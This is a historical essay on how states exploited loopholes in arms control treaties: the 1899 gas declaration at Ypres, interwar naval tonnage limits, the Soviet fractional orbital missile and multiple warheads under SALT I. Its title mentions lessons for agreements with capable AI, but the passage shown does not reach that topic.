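# Loopholes in arms control and environmental treaties, and lessons for agreements with more capable AI

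## What is a treaty loophole, and why do agreements have them?

A treaty loophole is a gap in an international agreement that lets a party defeat the agreement's purpose while keeping to its wording. Governments have found such gaps in treaties on warships, nuclear missiles, whaling and industrial gases. Diplomats have tried to prevent this by drafting more carefully, inspecting one another's conduct and appealing to the treaty's purpose, but the results vary widely between treaties. One of the simplest and oldest cases in modern arms control comes from a single sentence about poison gas.

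### The gas declaration of 1899 and the attack at Ypres

In July 1899 the first Hague Peace Conference, a meeting of governments that hoped to limit armaments and restrain the conduct of war, ended with a short declaration on gas. In the text that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the parties promise "to abstain from the use of projectiles", but only those "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The promise held only in a war among the parties, and it lapsed if a state outside the declaration joined either side. The conference also adopted general rules for war on land, and Article 23(a) of those rules forbade poison and poisoned arms without mentioning any particular way of delivering the poison.

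On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops released some 150 tons of chlorine from more than 5,000 steel cylinders in their front line, without using any projectiles. The wind carried the gas into the French and British trenches, and it killed about a thousand men.

Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the German gas programme, told a parliamentary committee in the early 1920s that the declaration did not cover Germany's use of gas, because German forces had released it either without shells, as at Ypres, or in shells that also carried explosive. Miloš Vec's *Challenging the Laws of War by Technology, Blazing Nationalism and Militarism* (2017) collects further arguments from other German writers: that the declaration did not apply to this war at all, that chlorine was not a "poison" in the sense of Article 23(a), that gas caused no unnecessary suffering, and that France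 had used gas first, so Germany was only retaliating. Albrecht Mendelssohn Bartholdy, one of the few German lawyers to criticise this case, still conceded that the ambiguities in the rules had left many back doors open.

The claim about France is in tension with the others. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act that answers an earlier unlawful act, so a state that pleads reprisal admits, as Vec points out, that the rule forbids what it did. Modern historians reject the plea, but it had some basis in the wording of the ban. The official *German Statement on the Use of Poison Gas* (1915) reprinted a French War Ministry memorandum from February of that year on hand grenades and rifle cartridges that gave off an irritating vapour, described as "not deadly, at least when small quantities are used". Chlorine was far more harmful, but the French cartridge was a projectile whose only purpose was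 to spread vapour, so by the wording alone it was arguably closer to the ban than the German cylinders were. It was lawful only on a narrow reading of "deleterious".

Britain replied to the cylinder argument on 18 May 1915, when a member of the House of Commons asked whether any convention forbade asphyxiating gas that did not come from a projectile. Harold Tennant, answering for the War Office, conceded that the declaration named only projectiles. But according to Hansard (1915), the official record of parliamentary debates, he added that "the diffusion of the gases was the object of the prohibition", not the means of spreading them.

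German writers also appealed to the purpose of the rules. A semi-official article in the *Cologne Gazette*, which a New Zealand newspaper carried as *Defence of Use of Gas* (*Evening Post*, 1915), argued that the "basic idea" of the Hague agreement was to prevent unnecessary killing. According to the article, gas shells rain down on men who cannot see them coming, while a drifting cloud merely forces men out of a position, much as flooding does. The argument is factually weak, since the chlorine killed men who had no masks and little chance to escape, but it shows that a party can dispute a treaty's purpose about as easily as its words.

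The word "sole" opened a second gap, for shells. German lawyers argued that a shell that scattered metal fragments as well as gas had two purposes and so fell outside the ban. The first German gas shells did contain a large charge of high explosive. *Encyclopedia Britannica*'s *Poison Gas Warfare*, an article from just after the war, leaves open whether the designers meant to satisfy the declaration or simply wanted a shell that did both jobs. It did neither well, because the explosion dispersed most of the gas. British officials tended to leave out the word "sole". Britain's note of accession of August 1907, held in the British foreign ministry's FCDO treaty archive, cites the promise without it, and Lord Kitchener, the war minister, omitted it again in the House of Lords in April 1915, according to the newspaper report *Asphyxiating Gases*. Without the word, the German argument about shells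 would have failed, but the declaration would still not have covered gas released from cylinders.

### Letter, spirit and the line between a loophole and a violation

The letter of a treaty is its wording, and the spirit is what the parties meant that wording to achieve. *Encyclopedia Britannica* judged that the Germans at Ypres had "certainly" transgressed the spirit of the Hague rules, whatever one made of the letter. On that view, Ypres is a loophole in the strict sense. A violation, by contrast, is conduct that the wording forbids, such as delivering the same chlorine in shells that held nothing else. Circumvention is a broader term for reaching a forbidden result by a route the text does not forbid. Using a loophole is one form of it, and leaving the shelling to an ally that never signed is another.

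These labels depend on which text one reads. The attack at Ypres exploited a gap in the declaration but quite possibly broke Article 23(a). If chlorine is a poison, Germany violated that article and the argument about projectiles is irrelevant. Lawyers before the war had given little thought to whether gas was a poison. In the commentaries that Vec surveys, "poison" nearly always means fouled wells, tainted food or infected weapons, although a French professor, Frantz Despagnet, discussed in 1905 whether poisoning the air was like poisoning water.

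It is also uncertain whether anyone in Berlin was looking for a gap, since a party can use one for practical reasons and find the legal argument later. Historians have found no document from the time that records the motive for the attack. Haber had wanted to use artillery shells but settled for cylinders because the army needed to save ammunition. Years afterwards, he testified that Erich von Falkenhayn, the chief of the General Staff, had apparently reviewed the legality of gas himself and had no doubts about it, but Haber was speaking about a decision that others were calling a crime.

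### Gaps nobody foresaw and gaps left open on purpose

According to *Encyclopedia Britannica*, the delegates did not mention cylinders because the method "had apparently not then been generally foreseen", and they would have banned gas more explicitly if it had been. That seems right but incomplete, because the idea of a gas cloud was not new. During the Crimean War, more than forty years before the Hague conference, Lord Dundonald had proposed using asphyxiating smoke against Sebastopol, and the British Cabinet had turned him down. The delegates of 1899 had no reason to take a gas cloud seriously as a weapon. It became a serious one only later, with industrial chemistry and trench warfare.

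All parties know about other gaps when they sign. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water left underground tests lawful. American, British and Soviet negotiators had argued for years over a complete ban, but they could not agree on inspections inside each other's territory, which the Americans wanted because a small underground explosion is hard to tell from an earthquake. They signed the partial ban instead, and both superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. In *Worst Ever Treaty Provisions* (2012), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, the arms control historian Michael Krepon counted the missing underground ban among the worst omissions from arms control agreements, along with the failure of the 1972 SALT I agreement to stop missiles with multiple warheads. He classed such omissions as having been "out of reach".

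Whether the underground exception is a loophole depends on what one thinks the treaty was for. Its preamble gives two aims, to end all nuclear test explosions and to end radioactive contamination of the environment. Underground tests defeated the first aim but did comparatively little damage to the second. Such ambiguity about purpose is common. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, says governments negotiate limits on weapons to disarm, to make the military balance more stable, or to gain an advantage over a rival. The agreements that succeeded have tended to serve more than one of these purposes, with different supporters backing the same text for different reasons. An appeal to the spirit of a treaty therefore assumes a shared purpose that the parties may not have had.

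The two kinds of gap need different remedies. Better technical advice, or a duty to review the text every few years, might have caught the gap involving the cylinders. Better drafting would not have closed the underground exception in 1963, because the drafters already knew about it. The governments would first have had to settle the dispute over inspection that produced it.

### Why drafters cannot close every gap

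Economists have a formal theory of incomplete contracts, which are agreements that do not say what should happen in every circumstance. All real agreements are incomplete. When a landlord and a tenant run into something their lease omits, a court can supply the missing term. The countries at war in 1915 had no court that could rule on chlorine while the fighting went on, so each side filled the gap for itself. Within days of Ypres, the British government had ordered preparations to retaliate in kind, and British troops released chlorine at Loos on 25 September.

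Limited foresight is the most obvious cause of incompleteness, but negotiators may also narrow a ban to protect weapons they want to keep, which is probably why the delegates included the word "sole." Ordinary high-explosive shells also give off noxious fumes. In the South African War, which began a few months after the Hague conference, the Boers complained about the fumes from British shells. A ban on every projectile that spread harmful gas might have covered much of the world's artillery, and no great power would have signed it. "Sole" limited the ban to the weapon the delegates had in mind, but it also created the loophole.

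The delegates could have drawn the line more exactly, but they would have had to settle which devices and gases counted, and how much gas a shell could release before spreading gas became one of its objects. Each point needed the consent of more than two dozen governments and gave reluctant ones something to object to. Vec reports that many military men already distrusted the prohibitions because they wanted to keep the option of better weapons in the future. Precise terms take longer to negotiate, and trying to settle them can prevent an agreement altogether.

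Vague wording avoids some of that problem, as the later gas treaties show. After the war the victors dropped the references to projectiles and their sole object. The Treaty of Versailles (1919), an unratified treaty signed at Washington (1922) and the Geneva Protocol (1925) all used nearly the same formula, which in the Protocol covers "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in wartime, along with any liquid, material or device that works in a similar way. The formula applies whether the gas comes from a shell or a cylinder. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in the third volume of *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1973), found that the states at Geneva disagreed about whether they were restating existing law or making a new and wider rule. The text let both groups sign, but it also postponed an argument about its outer limits. When American forces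 used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, the United States and its allies did not dispute that chemical warfare was illegal, but claimed that these agents fell outside the prohibition.

More definitions would not necessarily have helped, because every definition leaves some cases out. In 1913 British officials looked into tear gas for military use and took the word "deleterious" to cover only gases that did permanent harm, which allowed the research. Antoine Pillet, a law professor at the Sorbonne, argued in 1918 that Article 23(a) covered only liquid and solid poisons, since the conference had dealt with gas elsewhere. If he was right, the special rule on gas shells had narrowed the general rule on poison, and the delegates of 1899 would have protected soldiers better against chlorine clouds if they had never mentioned gas. The later response to this problem, the general purpose criterion,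 bans a substance based on its intended use rather than its name or container. According to the disarmament blog The Trench, diplomats first set it out in full in a draft treaty at the disarmament conference of 1932–1934, and it is now central to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.

Negotiators should not rely too heavily on vague wording. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, compared historical attempts at arms control from antiquity onwards and concluded that simple, clear lines such as "no gas" hold better than ambiguous ones, because each state knows what the others expect of it. The 1899 declaration was reasonably clear about shells filled only with gas, but those shells were only part of what the parties wanted to prevent.

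### Five questions for the later cases

The same questions apply to naval treaties, missile limits, whaling rules and carbon markets:

1. What was the exact wording?
2. Where did the gap lie: in a definition, a counting rule, an exemption, or a subject the text left out?
3. Did the negotiators foresee it, and if so, why did they leave it open?
4. How did the conduct come to light?
5. What closed the gap, if anything did?

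The fourth question was easy to answer at Ypres because the victims could see the gas cloud coming. But a government can exploit other gaps quietly for years, and even a well-drafted rule is of little use until someone finds out.

The recorded cases of treaty loopholes are not a fair sample. Historians write about treaties that failed spectacularly, while a gap that every party noticed and left alone causes no scandal and leaves few documents. Secrecy also skews the record. *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that historians struggle to judge whether particular negotiations succeeded because so few documents from the Soviet Union and other key states are available. Without a count of unused gaps, nobody can calculate how often treaties fail through loopholes.

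Scharre and Lamberth rank the ban on blinding lasers among the clear successes of arms control, but its text has had a gap for three decades that hardly anyone outside the field has heard of. Its drafters in 1995 seem to have learned from the earlier use of the word "sole", because they covered lasers designed to blind permanently as their only combat function or as one of several. They still left out lasers that blind people as a side effect of some other military use.

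## How did navies get round limits on tonnage and guns between the wars?

After the First World War the victors, and later the five largest naval powers, set limits on the number, tonnage and gun calibre of warships. Such limits depend on a definition of what is counted and a way of measuring it, and navies found loopholes in both, even though a number looks harder to evade than a phrase like "sole object". Some navies also violated the limits outright by lying about the weight of their ships, sometimes while using a loophole for the same ship.

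### The limits in four treaties

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) bound only Germany. Article 181 allowed it six old battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers, twelve torpedo boats and no submarines (Office of the Historian, *Section II.—Naval clauses (Art. 181 to 197)*). Under Article 190, Germany could replace each battleship after twenty years with an "armoured ship" of at most 10,000 tons. Article 190 didn't limit guns, but Article 192 let the victors set the fleet's allowance of arms.

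The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the navies of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, mainly their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The five powers agreed to scrap many of these ships, cap the total tonnage of the rest and, with a few exceptions, start no new ones for ten years. The London treaty of 1930 extended the ban on new capital ships and added limits on smaller ships. A second London treaty, in 1936, dropped the caps on each country's total tonnage and limited only the size and guns of each ship.

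| Treaty | Battleships | Aircraft carriers | Cruisers | National totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles, 1919 (Germany only) | 10,000 tons | Not mentioned | 6,000 tons | 6 armoured ships, 6 light cruisers |
| Washington, 1922 | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | 27,000 tons (two of up to 33,000), 8-inch guns | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Capital ships: US and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each. Carriers: US and Britain 135,000 each, Japan 81,000, France and Italy 60,000 each |
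| London, 1930 | No new ships in 1931–1936, with exceptions for France and Italy | As before, but now counted at any size | As before, but divided at 6.1-inch guns | Heavy cruisers: US 18, Britain 15, Japan 12. Light cruisers: US 143,500 tons, Britain 192,200, Japan 100,450 |
| London, 1936 | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16 if a Washington power stayed out) | 23,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns | None |

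The Washington treaty's definitions mattered as much as its numerical limits. The official American print, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), defines a capital ship as a warship, other than an aircraft carrier, that exceeds 10,000 tons or carries a gun of more than 8 inches (203 mm). It defines an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons "designed for the specific and exclusive purpose of carrying aircraft". Navies could build as many other warships as they liked, each weighing up to 10,000 tons and carrying guns of up to 8 inches.

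### What "standard displacement" left out

A ship's displacement is the weight of water it pushes aside, which equals its own weight. That weight falls as the ship uses up fuel and stores, so the parties had to agree how heavily loaded a ship should be when measured. The blog post *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Naval Gazing, 2018) explains that the obvious choice was to measure a ship with some fixed fraction of its fuel, water and supplies on board. The American delegates objected because their ships had to cross the Pacific, so they would have used part of their allowance for fuel while a navy that stayed in the Mediterranean, such as Italy's, used it for guns and armour. Other accounts credit the British with the same argument, based on the distances within their empire.

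The compromise was "standard displacement", which a designer would work out like this:

1. Take the finished ship, with its hull, engines, armour and guns.
2. Add the crew, ammunition, food, drinking water and all the stores "intended to be carried in war".
3. Leave out the fuel and the reserve feed water, which is the spare fresh water for the boilers.

Under the treaties, a ship's displacement was measured without fuel, although no ship ever went to sea in that condition, as Naval Gazing points out. Long range therefore used up less of the tonnage allowance than it otherwise would have. Oil, unlike armour, did not count towards the allowance, although the larger hull needed to hold it did.

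The formula also rewarded designers who found a use for a liquid that did not count. Liquid in the side of a ship can absorb part of the force of a torpedo, and the best-known claim about the treaty is that Britain used water in this way in *Nelson* and *Rodney*, the two battleships that the treaty allowed it to build during the holiday. Both ships did have water-filled compartments inside the hull as protection against torpedoes. It is less clear that the water was exempt, because the definition leaves out reserve feed water, not all water, and water that a ship needs in battle sounds more like something "intended to be carried in war". When the drafters of 1930 defined displacement for submarines, they expressly left out "ballast water of any kind", but they made no such change for surface ships.

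So Britain had to class the water as reserve feed water, or leave the compartments dry in peacetime and fill them before a battle. Naval Gazing mentions the second trick in a comment under its post, but doesn't tie it to *Nelson*.

The weights make the claim plausible. Navypedia's *NELSON battleships* lists *Nelson* at 33,313 tons standard and 41,250 tons fully loaded "with buoyancy spaces filled", a difference of about 7,900 tons. Fuel accounts for roughly 3,800 tons, which leaves some 4,100 for feed water, protective water and anything else the definition excluded. *Nelson* was about 1,700 tons under the limit, so it needed the exclusion to comply only if the protective water weighed more than that. It may well have, but these figures do not separate protective water from feed water. The British also saved a lot of weight by ordinary means. They put all three main turrets forward of the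 bridge so that the heavy armour had less length to cover, accepted a top speed of only 23 knots, and used aluminium fittings and fir decks.

The Americans needed a bolder reading of the treaty for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers converted into carriers. The treaty allowed 33,000 tons for such a conversion, but the ships came out at 36,000. Another clause let a navy add up to 3,000 tons to "existing tonnage" for protection against aircraft and submarines, and the United States decided that this covered its new carriers. The argument is weak, because the clause deals with the reconstruction of ships that a navy already had. But the Americans did not hide what they were doing. According to Naval Gazing, they listed the ships at 33,000 tons with an asterisk.

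### Germany's Deutschland class

The victors expected the 10,000-ton limit to leave Germany with slow coastal defence ships like those of the Scandinavian navies. The German navy considered a similar 22-knot design with four 15-inch guns, but instead built three faster ships, *Deutschland*, *Admiral Scheer* and *Admiral Graf Spee*. Each had six 11-inch (28 cm) guns, fairly thin armour and a design speed of 26 knots.

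Germany had not signed the Washington treaty, so it could put 11-inch guns on a hull the size of a cruiser. The British called these ships "pocket battleships". The design was awkward for the Washington powers because their own rules had left them with no comparable ships. The new 10,000-ton ships they built could carry only 8-inch guns, and most of their battleships were slower than the German ships.

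Much of this was lawful engineering. Welding instead of riveting cut the hull's weight by about 15 per cent, and diesel engines saved more. The Office of the Historian's note to Article 190 credits such methods and describes the ships as "within the tonnage limit of 10,000 tons", but that was only the declared figure. *Deutschland* displaced about 10,600 tons, *Admiral Scheer* 11,550 and *Admiral Graf Spee* 12,340, so the excess grew from 6 to 23 per cent over the class. Article 190 does not specify how to measure displacement, but these are standard displacements, which already exclude fuel.

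Germany therefore used a loophole to fit the guns, but broke the treaty with the extra weight. For the first ship, the loophole mattered far more. A *Deutschland* 600 tons lighter would probably have had the same guns and speed with a little less protection, and would have worried the British and French just as much.

When the Allies learned the details of the design, they tried to stop construction. Germany offered to give up the first ship if the Washington powers let Germany join their treaty with an allowance of 125,000 tons of capital ships. Britain and the United States were inclined to make concessions, but France refused to reopen the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies had no legal grounds to stop the ships because, according to the figures Germany declared, it had broken no rule.

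### The race in 10,000-ton cruisers

The delegates to the Washington conference knew they were leaving a gap for cruisers, but they could not agree how to close it. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, had opened the conference with a plan to cap every category of ship. Britain wanted 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept, and the argument became so heated that the delegates dropped the cap on cruisers. They kept only the limits on each ship, which they set to fit Britain's existing Hawkins class. The 1963 treaty left out underground tests for a similar reason.

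The upper limit soon became the normal size for cruisers. Because battleship construction was frozen, the major navies competed in building "treaty cruisers" of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Most of this building was lawful, and not every designer used the full allowance. The first American treaty cruiser, *Pensacola*, carried ten 8-inch guns and displaced 9,100 tons, some 900 under the limit.

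Closing the gap took eight years and two conferences. At Geneva in 1927 the Americans proposed capping cruisers at around 250,000 tons. The British needed at least twice that, and wanted to divide cruisers into a heavy type and a cheaper light type with 6-inch guns. Japan cared mainly about its ratio to the other two. The conference failed. *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (Naval Gazing, 2019) attributes the success at London in 1930 to embarrassment over that failure and to the worldwide depression, which made every navy harder to pay for. The London treaty adopted the British division and capped heavy cruisers by number as well as tonnage, but France and Italy refused to join this part.

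The Americans then spotted a possible gap in the new text. Article 19 let a party replace old ships within a "category", but heavy and light cruisers were only sub-categories, so a navy might have claimed the right to replace an old light cruiser with a heavy one. Within seven weeks of the signing, Japan and Britain had both confirmed in writing that "category" also meant sub-category, in correspondence that NavWeaps reproduces with the treaty in *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The gap was unusually easy to close, probably because nobody had yet built a ship that depended on the other reading.

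### Japan's carrier Ryūjō

The Washington Treaty did not count a carrier of 10,000 tons or less as an aircraft carrier. It grouped these ships with cruisers as "other" warships, which a navy could build in any number. In November 1929 Japan laid down *Ryūjō*, a carrier with a planned displacement of about 8,000 tons. Two large conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, had already used up most of Japan's 81,000-ton carrier allowance, and *Ryūjō* would not count against the rest.

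The London treaty closed this gap five months later, while the ship was still on the slipway. Article 3 redefined a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed exclusively to carry aircraft. *Ryūjō* now counted in full against Japan's carrier tonnage, so Japan had less reason to keep her small. The navy added a second hangar, which doubled her capacity to 48 aircraft but made her top-heavy. By the end of her refits in 1936 she displaced about 10,400 tons, more than the 10,000 she had been designed to stay under. Japan built no more ships of her type.

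The new definition kept the word "exclusive", so a ship with a second purpose fell outside it. The word "sole" had created the same weakness in the gas declaration of 1899, but this time the drafters noticed. They agreed that a landing deck did not turn a cruiser into a carrier, and limited such decks to a quarter of the cruiser tonnage of each of the three main powers. In 1936 they replaced "exclusive" with "primarily".

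### Japan's Mogami class

By 1930 Japan had built or begun all twelve heavy cruisers the London treaty allowed it, so its next cruisers had to be light ones. The treaty defined a light cruiser by its guns, none of which could be above 6.1 inches (155 mm), and allowed it to be as large as a heavy cruiser. Japan built the four Mogami-class ships with fifteen 155 mm guns each. In 1939 and 1940 it replaced these with ten 203 mm guns per ship, which made the ships heavy cruisers.

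The new guns broke no treaty, because Japan's obligations had ended on 31 December 1936. It is less clear whether Japan planned the change from the start. A reader's comment on Naval Gazing lists the class among the best treaty dodges because the openings for the turrets were exactly the size that 8-inch mountings required. That would be strong evidence of planning, but the comment gives no source. If it is right, Japan had found a loophole, since the treaty classified a ship by the guns on board and did not cover guns that a navy could fit later.

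Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons, but Naval Gazing calls them "probably the most egregious violators of the treaty tonnage limit". Understating a light cruiser's weight hid any breach of the 10,000-ton limit and left room for more ships within the national total of 100,450 tons.

Governments could lie about a ship's weight because the treaties had no inspections. The parties only had to send one another each ship's tonnage and main dimensions, including its draught (how deep the hull sits in the water), and a government could falsify the draught along with the weight. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide an excess of perhaps 30 per cent in this way before the cheating became obvious.

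### The patches and escape clauses of 1936

Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the treaties, and it walked out of the next London conference. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty without it. Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, admitted in his *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* (1936) to two "regrettable but unavoidable omissions": Japan and Italy had not signed, and the treaty did not reduce total tonnage.

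Even so, the drafters had learned from the earlier cases. The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, requires four months' notice before a party makes alterations that would move a finished ship from one category to another, as Japan, which the treaty did not bind, was about to do with the Mogami class. It also forbids any new capital ship of less than 17,500 tons before 1943, apart from small vessels of up to 8,000 tons. Naval Gazing explains that, with no cap left on the number of capital ships, a navy could otherwise have built a cruiser of slightly more than 10,000 tons and called it a small battleship. The same rule would have stopped any party from copying *Deutschland*.

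The drafters dealt with states outside the treaty through "escalator" clauses, which released the parties from a limit if someone else exceeded it. The 1930 treaty already had one that allowed the three main powers to build more cruisers, destroyers and submarines if France or Italy, for example, built too many. The 1936 treaty had several. One raised the 14-inch limit on guns to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not accepted it by April 1937. Under Article 25, if an outsider authorised or built a ship above the limits, each party could depart from them as far as it thought its security required, after giving notice and consulting the others for three months. Another clause stopped parties from using one another's lawful shipbuilding as an excuse to exceed the limits.

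According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, the democracies suspected cheating but lacked the solid evidence to accuse anyone, and the escalator clause let them respond without a formal accusation.

Japan never accepted the 14-inch limit, so it lapsed, but Britain had already committed the first ships of its King George V class to 14-inch guns. In March 1938 the United States invoked Article 25 in response to reports that Japan was building oversized battleships. It had no proof, but noted that Japan "did not choose to furnish information" when asked. That June the United States, Britain and France raised the limit on battleships' displacement to 45,000 tons. They had greatly underestimated the Japanese ships, as *Yamato*, which Japan had laid down the previous November, would displace more than 60,000 tons.

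### Did the naval treaties fail?

*A century of disarmament*, in the Canadian *Legion Magazine*, calls the Washington treaty "something of a farce". It argues that every signatory betrayed at least the spirit of the agreement without serious consequences: the United States worked around the terms, Britain exploited a loophole, Italy misstated its tonnages, France built bigger ships in response, and Japan left. The charge is broadly fair, but it equates clever engineering with false declarations. A weight limit gives designers a reason to save weight, and doing so is hardly bad faith.

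The case for the treaties rests mainly on battleships, their primary target. After Britain began *Nelson* and *Rodney* at the end of 1922, none of the three largest navies laid down another battleship until 1937. France started one in 1932 and Italy two in 1934, under exceptions in the treaties. Michael Neiberg, a historian at the US Army War College quoted in *Legion Magazine*, says the Washington agreements contributed to the relative peace of the 1920s.

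Naval Gazing argues that the treaties also limited how far navies could cheat. A rival's "10,000-ton" cruiser that really weighed 12,000 tons was a nuisance, but without any treaty the rival might have built one of 20,000 tons with 10-inch guns. This seems right for the 1920s and early 1930s. A navy that cheated still had to stay reasonably close to the declared limit, and the excess weights of the *Deutschland* class fit that pattern.

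It is harder to say how much building the treaties prevented. Naval Gazing argues that fleets would probably not have been much larger without them, because British and American voters would not have paid for another arms race. That may be true of the later 1920s, but in 1922 the powers cancelled ships they had already ordered or begun, and they seem unlikely to have all done so at once without an agreement.

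The loopholes moved some of the competition into cruisers and small carriers, and the parties closed the worst of them within about eight years. Japan's departure, rather than the loopholes, ended the system. Japan left because it wanted a higher ratio of ships than the British and Americans would concede, and better definitions would not have settled that dispute.

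## How did nuclear powers exploit definitions and counting rules?

The naval treaties had no inspections, so a government could lie about a ship's weight. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites, and they mostly agreed to limit things a satellite could photograph, such as missile silos and submarines. This made outright lying harder. But these objects were often only stand-ins for what the parties feared, and governments exploited the difference.

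### The Soviet missile that never completed an orbit

The parties to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 promise in Article IV "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons", or station such weapons in space "in any other manner". The treaty came into force that October. On 3 November the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would enter orbit and come down before circling the earth once. The Americans called it the Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, or FOBS.

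An ordinary intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) never enters orbit. McNamara (1967) explained in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara* that it follows an arc that peaks about 800 miles up. A fractional orbital bombardment system (FOBS) would fly only about 100 miles up, below the view of some early-warning radars, and it could approach from the south. About three minutes and 500 miles from the target, a rocket engine would slow the payload so that it dropped. A FOBS would be less accurate than an ICBM and carry a smaller payload, and McNamara thought its only sensible use was a surprise attack on bomber bases. According to Time's *The Space Bomb*, American analysts had tracked eleven test launches since September 1966.

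When a reporter asked about the treaty, McNamara replied that the Soviets had "agreed not to place warheads in full orbit", and that a fractional orbit was not a full one. The word "full" does not appear in Article IV. Edward Welsh, who ran the staff of the president's space council, objected in a memo the next day. He wrote that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if it is brought down early. His reading fits the ordinary meaning of "orbit" better. He still saw no violation as long as the test vehicles carried no warheads, and nobody in Washington had evidence that they did.

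Spurgeon Keeny, on the National Security Council staff, agreed with Welsh about the warheads but not about the orbit. He argued that the treaty's negotiators had wanted to stop states from keeping bombs overhead in peacetime as a threat, and had deliberately not banned missiles that merely pass through space in a war. Keeny also thought McNamara had created a problem for later by stressing the difference between a partial orbit and a full one. The same Soviet vehicle could clearly make several orbits, and the Americans were hinting that a test in which it did so would be a violation, even if they had no evidence of a warhead on board.

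According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, State Department officials had no advance notice of the announcement and argued internally that nothing in the treaty limited it to full orbits. The administration overruled them. The department then went further than McNamara had, arguing in a cable to its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be lawful because the warhead "would not complete an orbit around the earth".

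Washington had several reasons to accept such a generous reading. The Space Review gives most weight to diplomacy, since the administration needed Soviet help to finish the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it cared about far more. The cable points to another reason. The United States had no plans for its own FOBS, but it would not feel constrained by the space treaty if it changed its mind. Tolerating the weapon was also becoming less risky militarily. In August, when *Intelligence Note 669 from Thomas L. Hughes to the Secretary* (Hughes, 1967) reported on the tests, the United States could not detect such an attack. By November it was bringing over-the-horizon radars into service.

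A stricter reading would have been hard to enforce. The Soviets had agreed to an earlier, non-binding pledge on condition that nobody would inspect payloads before launch, and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in 1966 that they could not tell whether a satellite carried a bomb.

The Soviet Union deployed the missile in 1968. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War* credits Moscow with the name and with the argument that an incomplete orbit complied with the letter of the treaty. McNamara's transcript suggests that the Americans came up with the name, and they certainly used the same argument to defend the Soviet missile in public.

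The 1979 SALT II (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) treaty closed the gap by naming the weapon. Its text, published by the American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, forbids the parties to develop, test or deploy systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". The word "including" implies that a fractional orbit counts as an orbit, as Welsh had argued. Because the ban also covered development and testing, nobody had to prove that a warhead was on board. The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle twelve of the eighteen FOBS launchers at its Tyura-Tam test range and to convert the other six, if it kept them, into launchers for testing other missiles.

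The United States never ratified SALT II, but according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Presidents Carter and Reagan agreed to comply as long as the Soviets did. The Soviet Union retired its orbital missiles in the early 1980s. It is hard to say how much the ban contributed to their retirement, because by then American satellites could detect a launch within moments and the missiles had lost most of their surprise.

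The START I treaty of 1991 repeated the ban and extended it to "a fraction of an Earth orbit". It expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, left the ban out. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a new missile, the Sarmat, with a film that showed it taking the long way round the globe to its target. The State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles but did not mention the Outer Space Treaty, so the 1967 reading of that treaty has apparently outlasted the ban.

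### Multiple warheads under SALT I

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements, a treaty on missile defences and a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Interim Agreement committed each side "not to start construction of additional fixed land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) launchers" (text reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement*, 1972). It capped launchers on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. A launcher is the silo or tube that holds one missile. The agreement did not limit warheads, and Article IV allowed "modernization and replacement" of the missiles.

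Both sides could therefore replace a missile that carried one warhead with a missile that carried several. The new missiles had multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which means that a small powered stage releases the warheads one by one, each towards its own target. The United States put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon missiles in submarines. The number of American launchers did not change:

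| American missiles | Launchers | Warheads, start of 1970 | Warheads, late 1970s |
|---|---|---|---|
| In silos | 1,054 | 1,054 | 2,154 |
| In submarines | 656 | 656 | About 5,100 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | About 7,300 |

(Some older submarine missiles carried three warheads that all fell on one target. The table counts each cluster as one.)

The Soviet Union followed a few years later with bigger missiles. It had about 1,500 ICBMs in 1972, nearly all with a single warhead. By the mid-1980s it had fewer than 1,400, but 818 of them had MIRVs: 150 SS-17s with four warheads each, 360 SS-19s with six and 308 SS-18s with up to ten. Those 818 missiles could carry 5,840 warheads.

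Many people foresaw this. Senator Edward Brooke campaigned against MIRV tests from 1969, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution that urged both countries to stop deploying new strategic weapons. Both delegations at SALT proposed MIRV bans that spring, but on terms the other could not accept. The Americans wanted to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviets wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests, because the Americans had already tested a MIRV and they had not.

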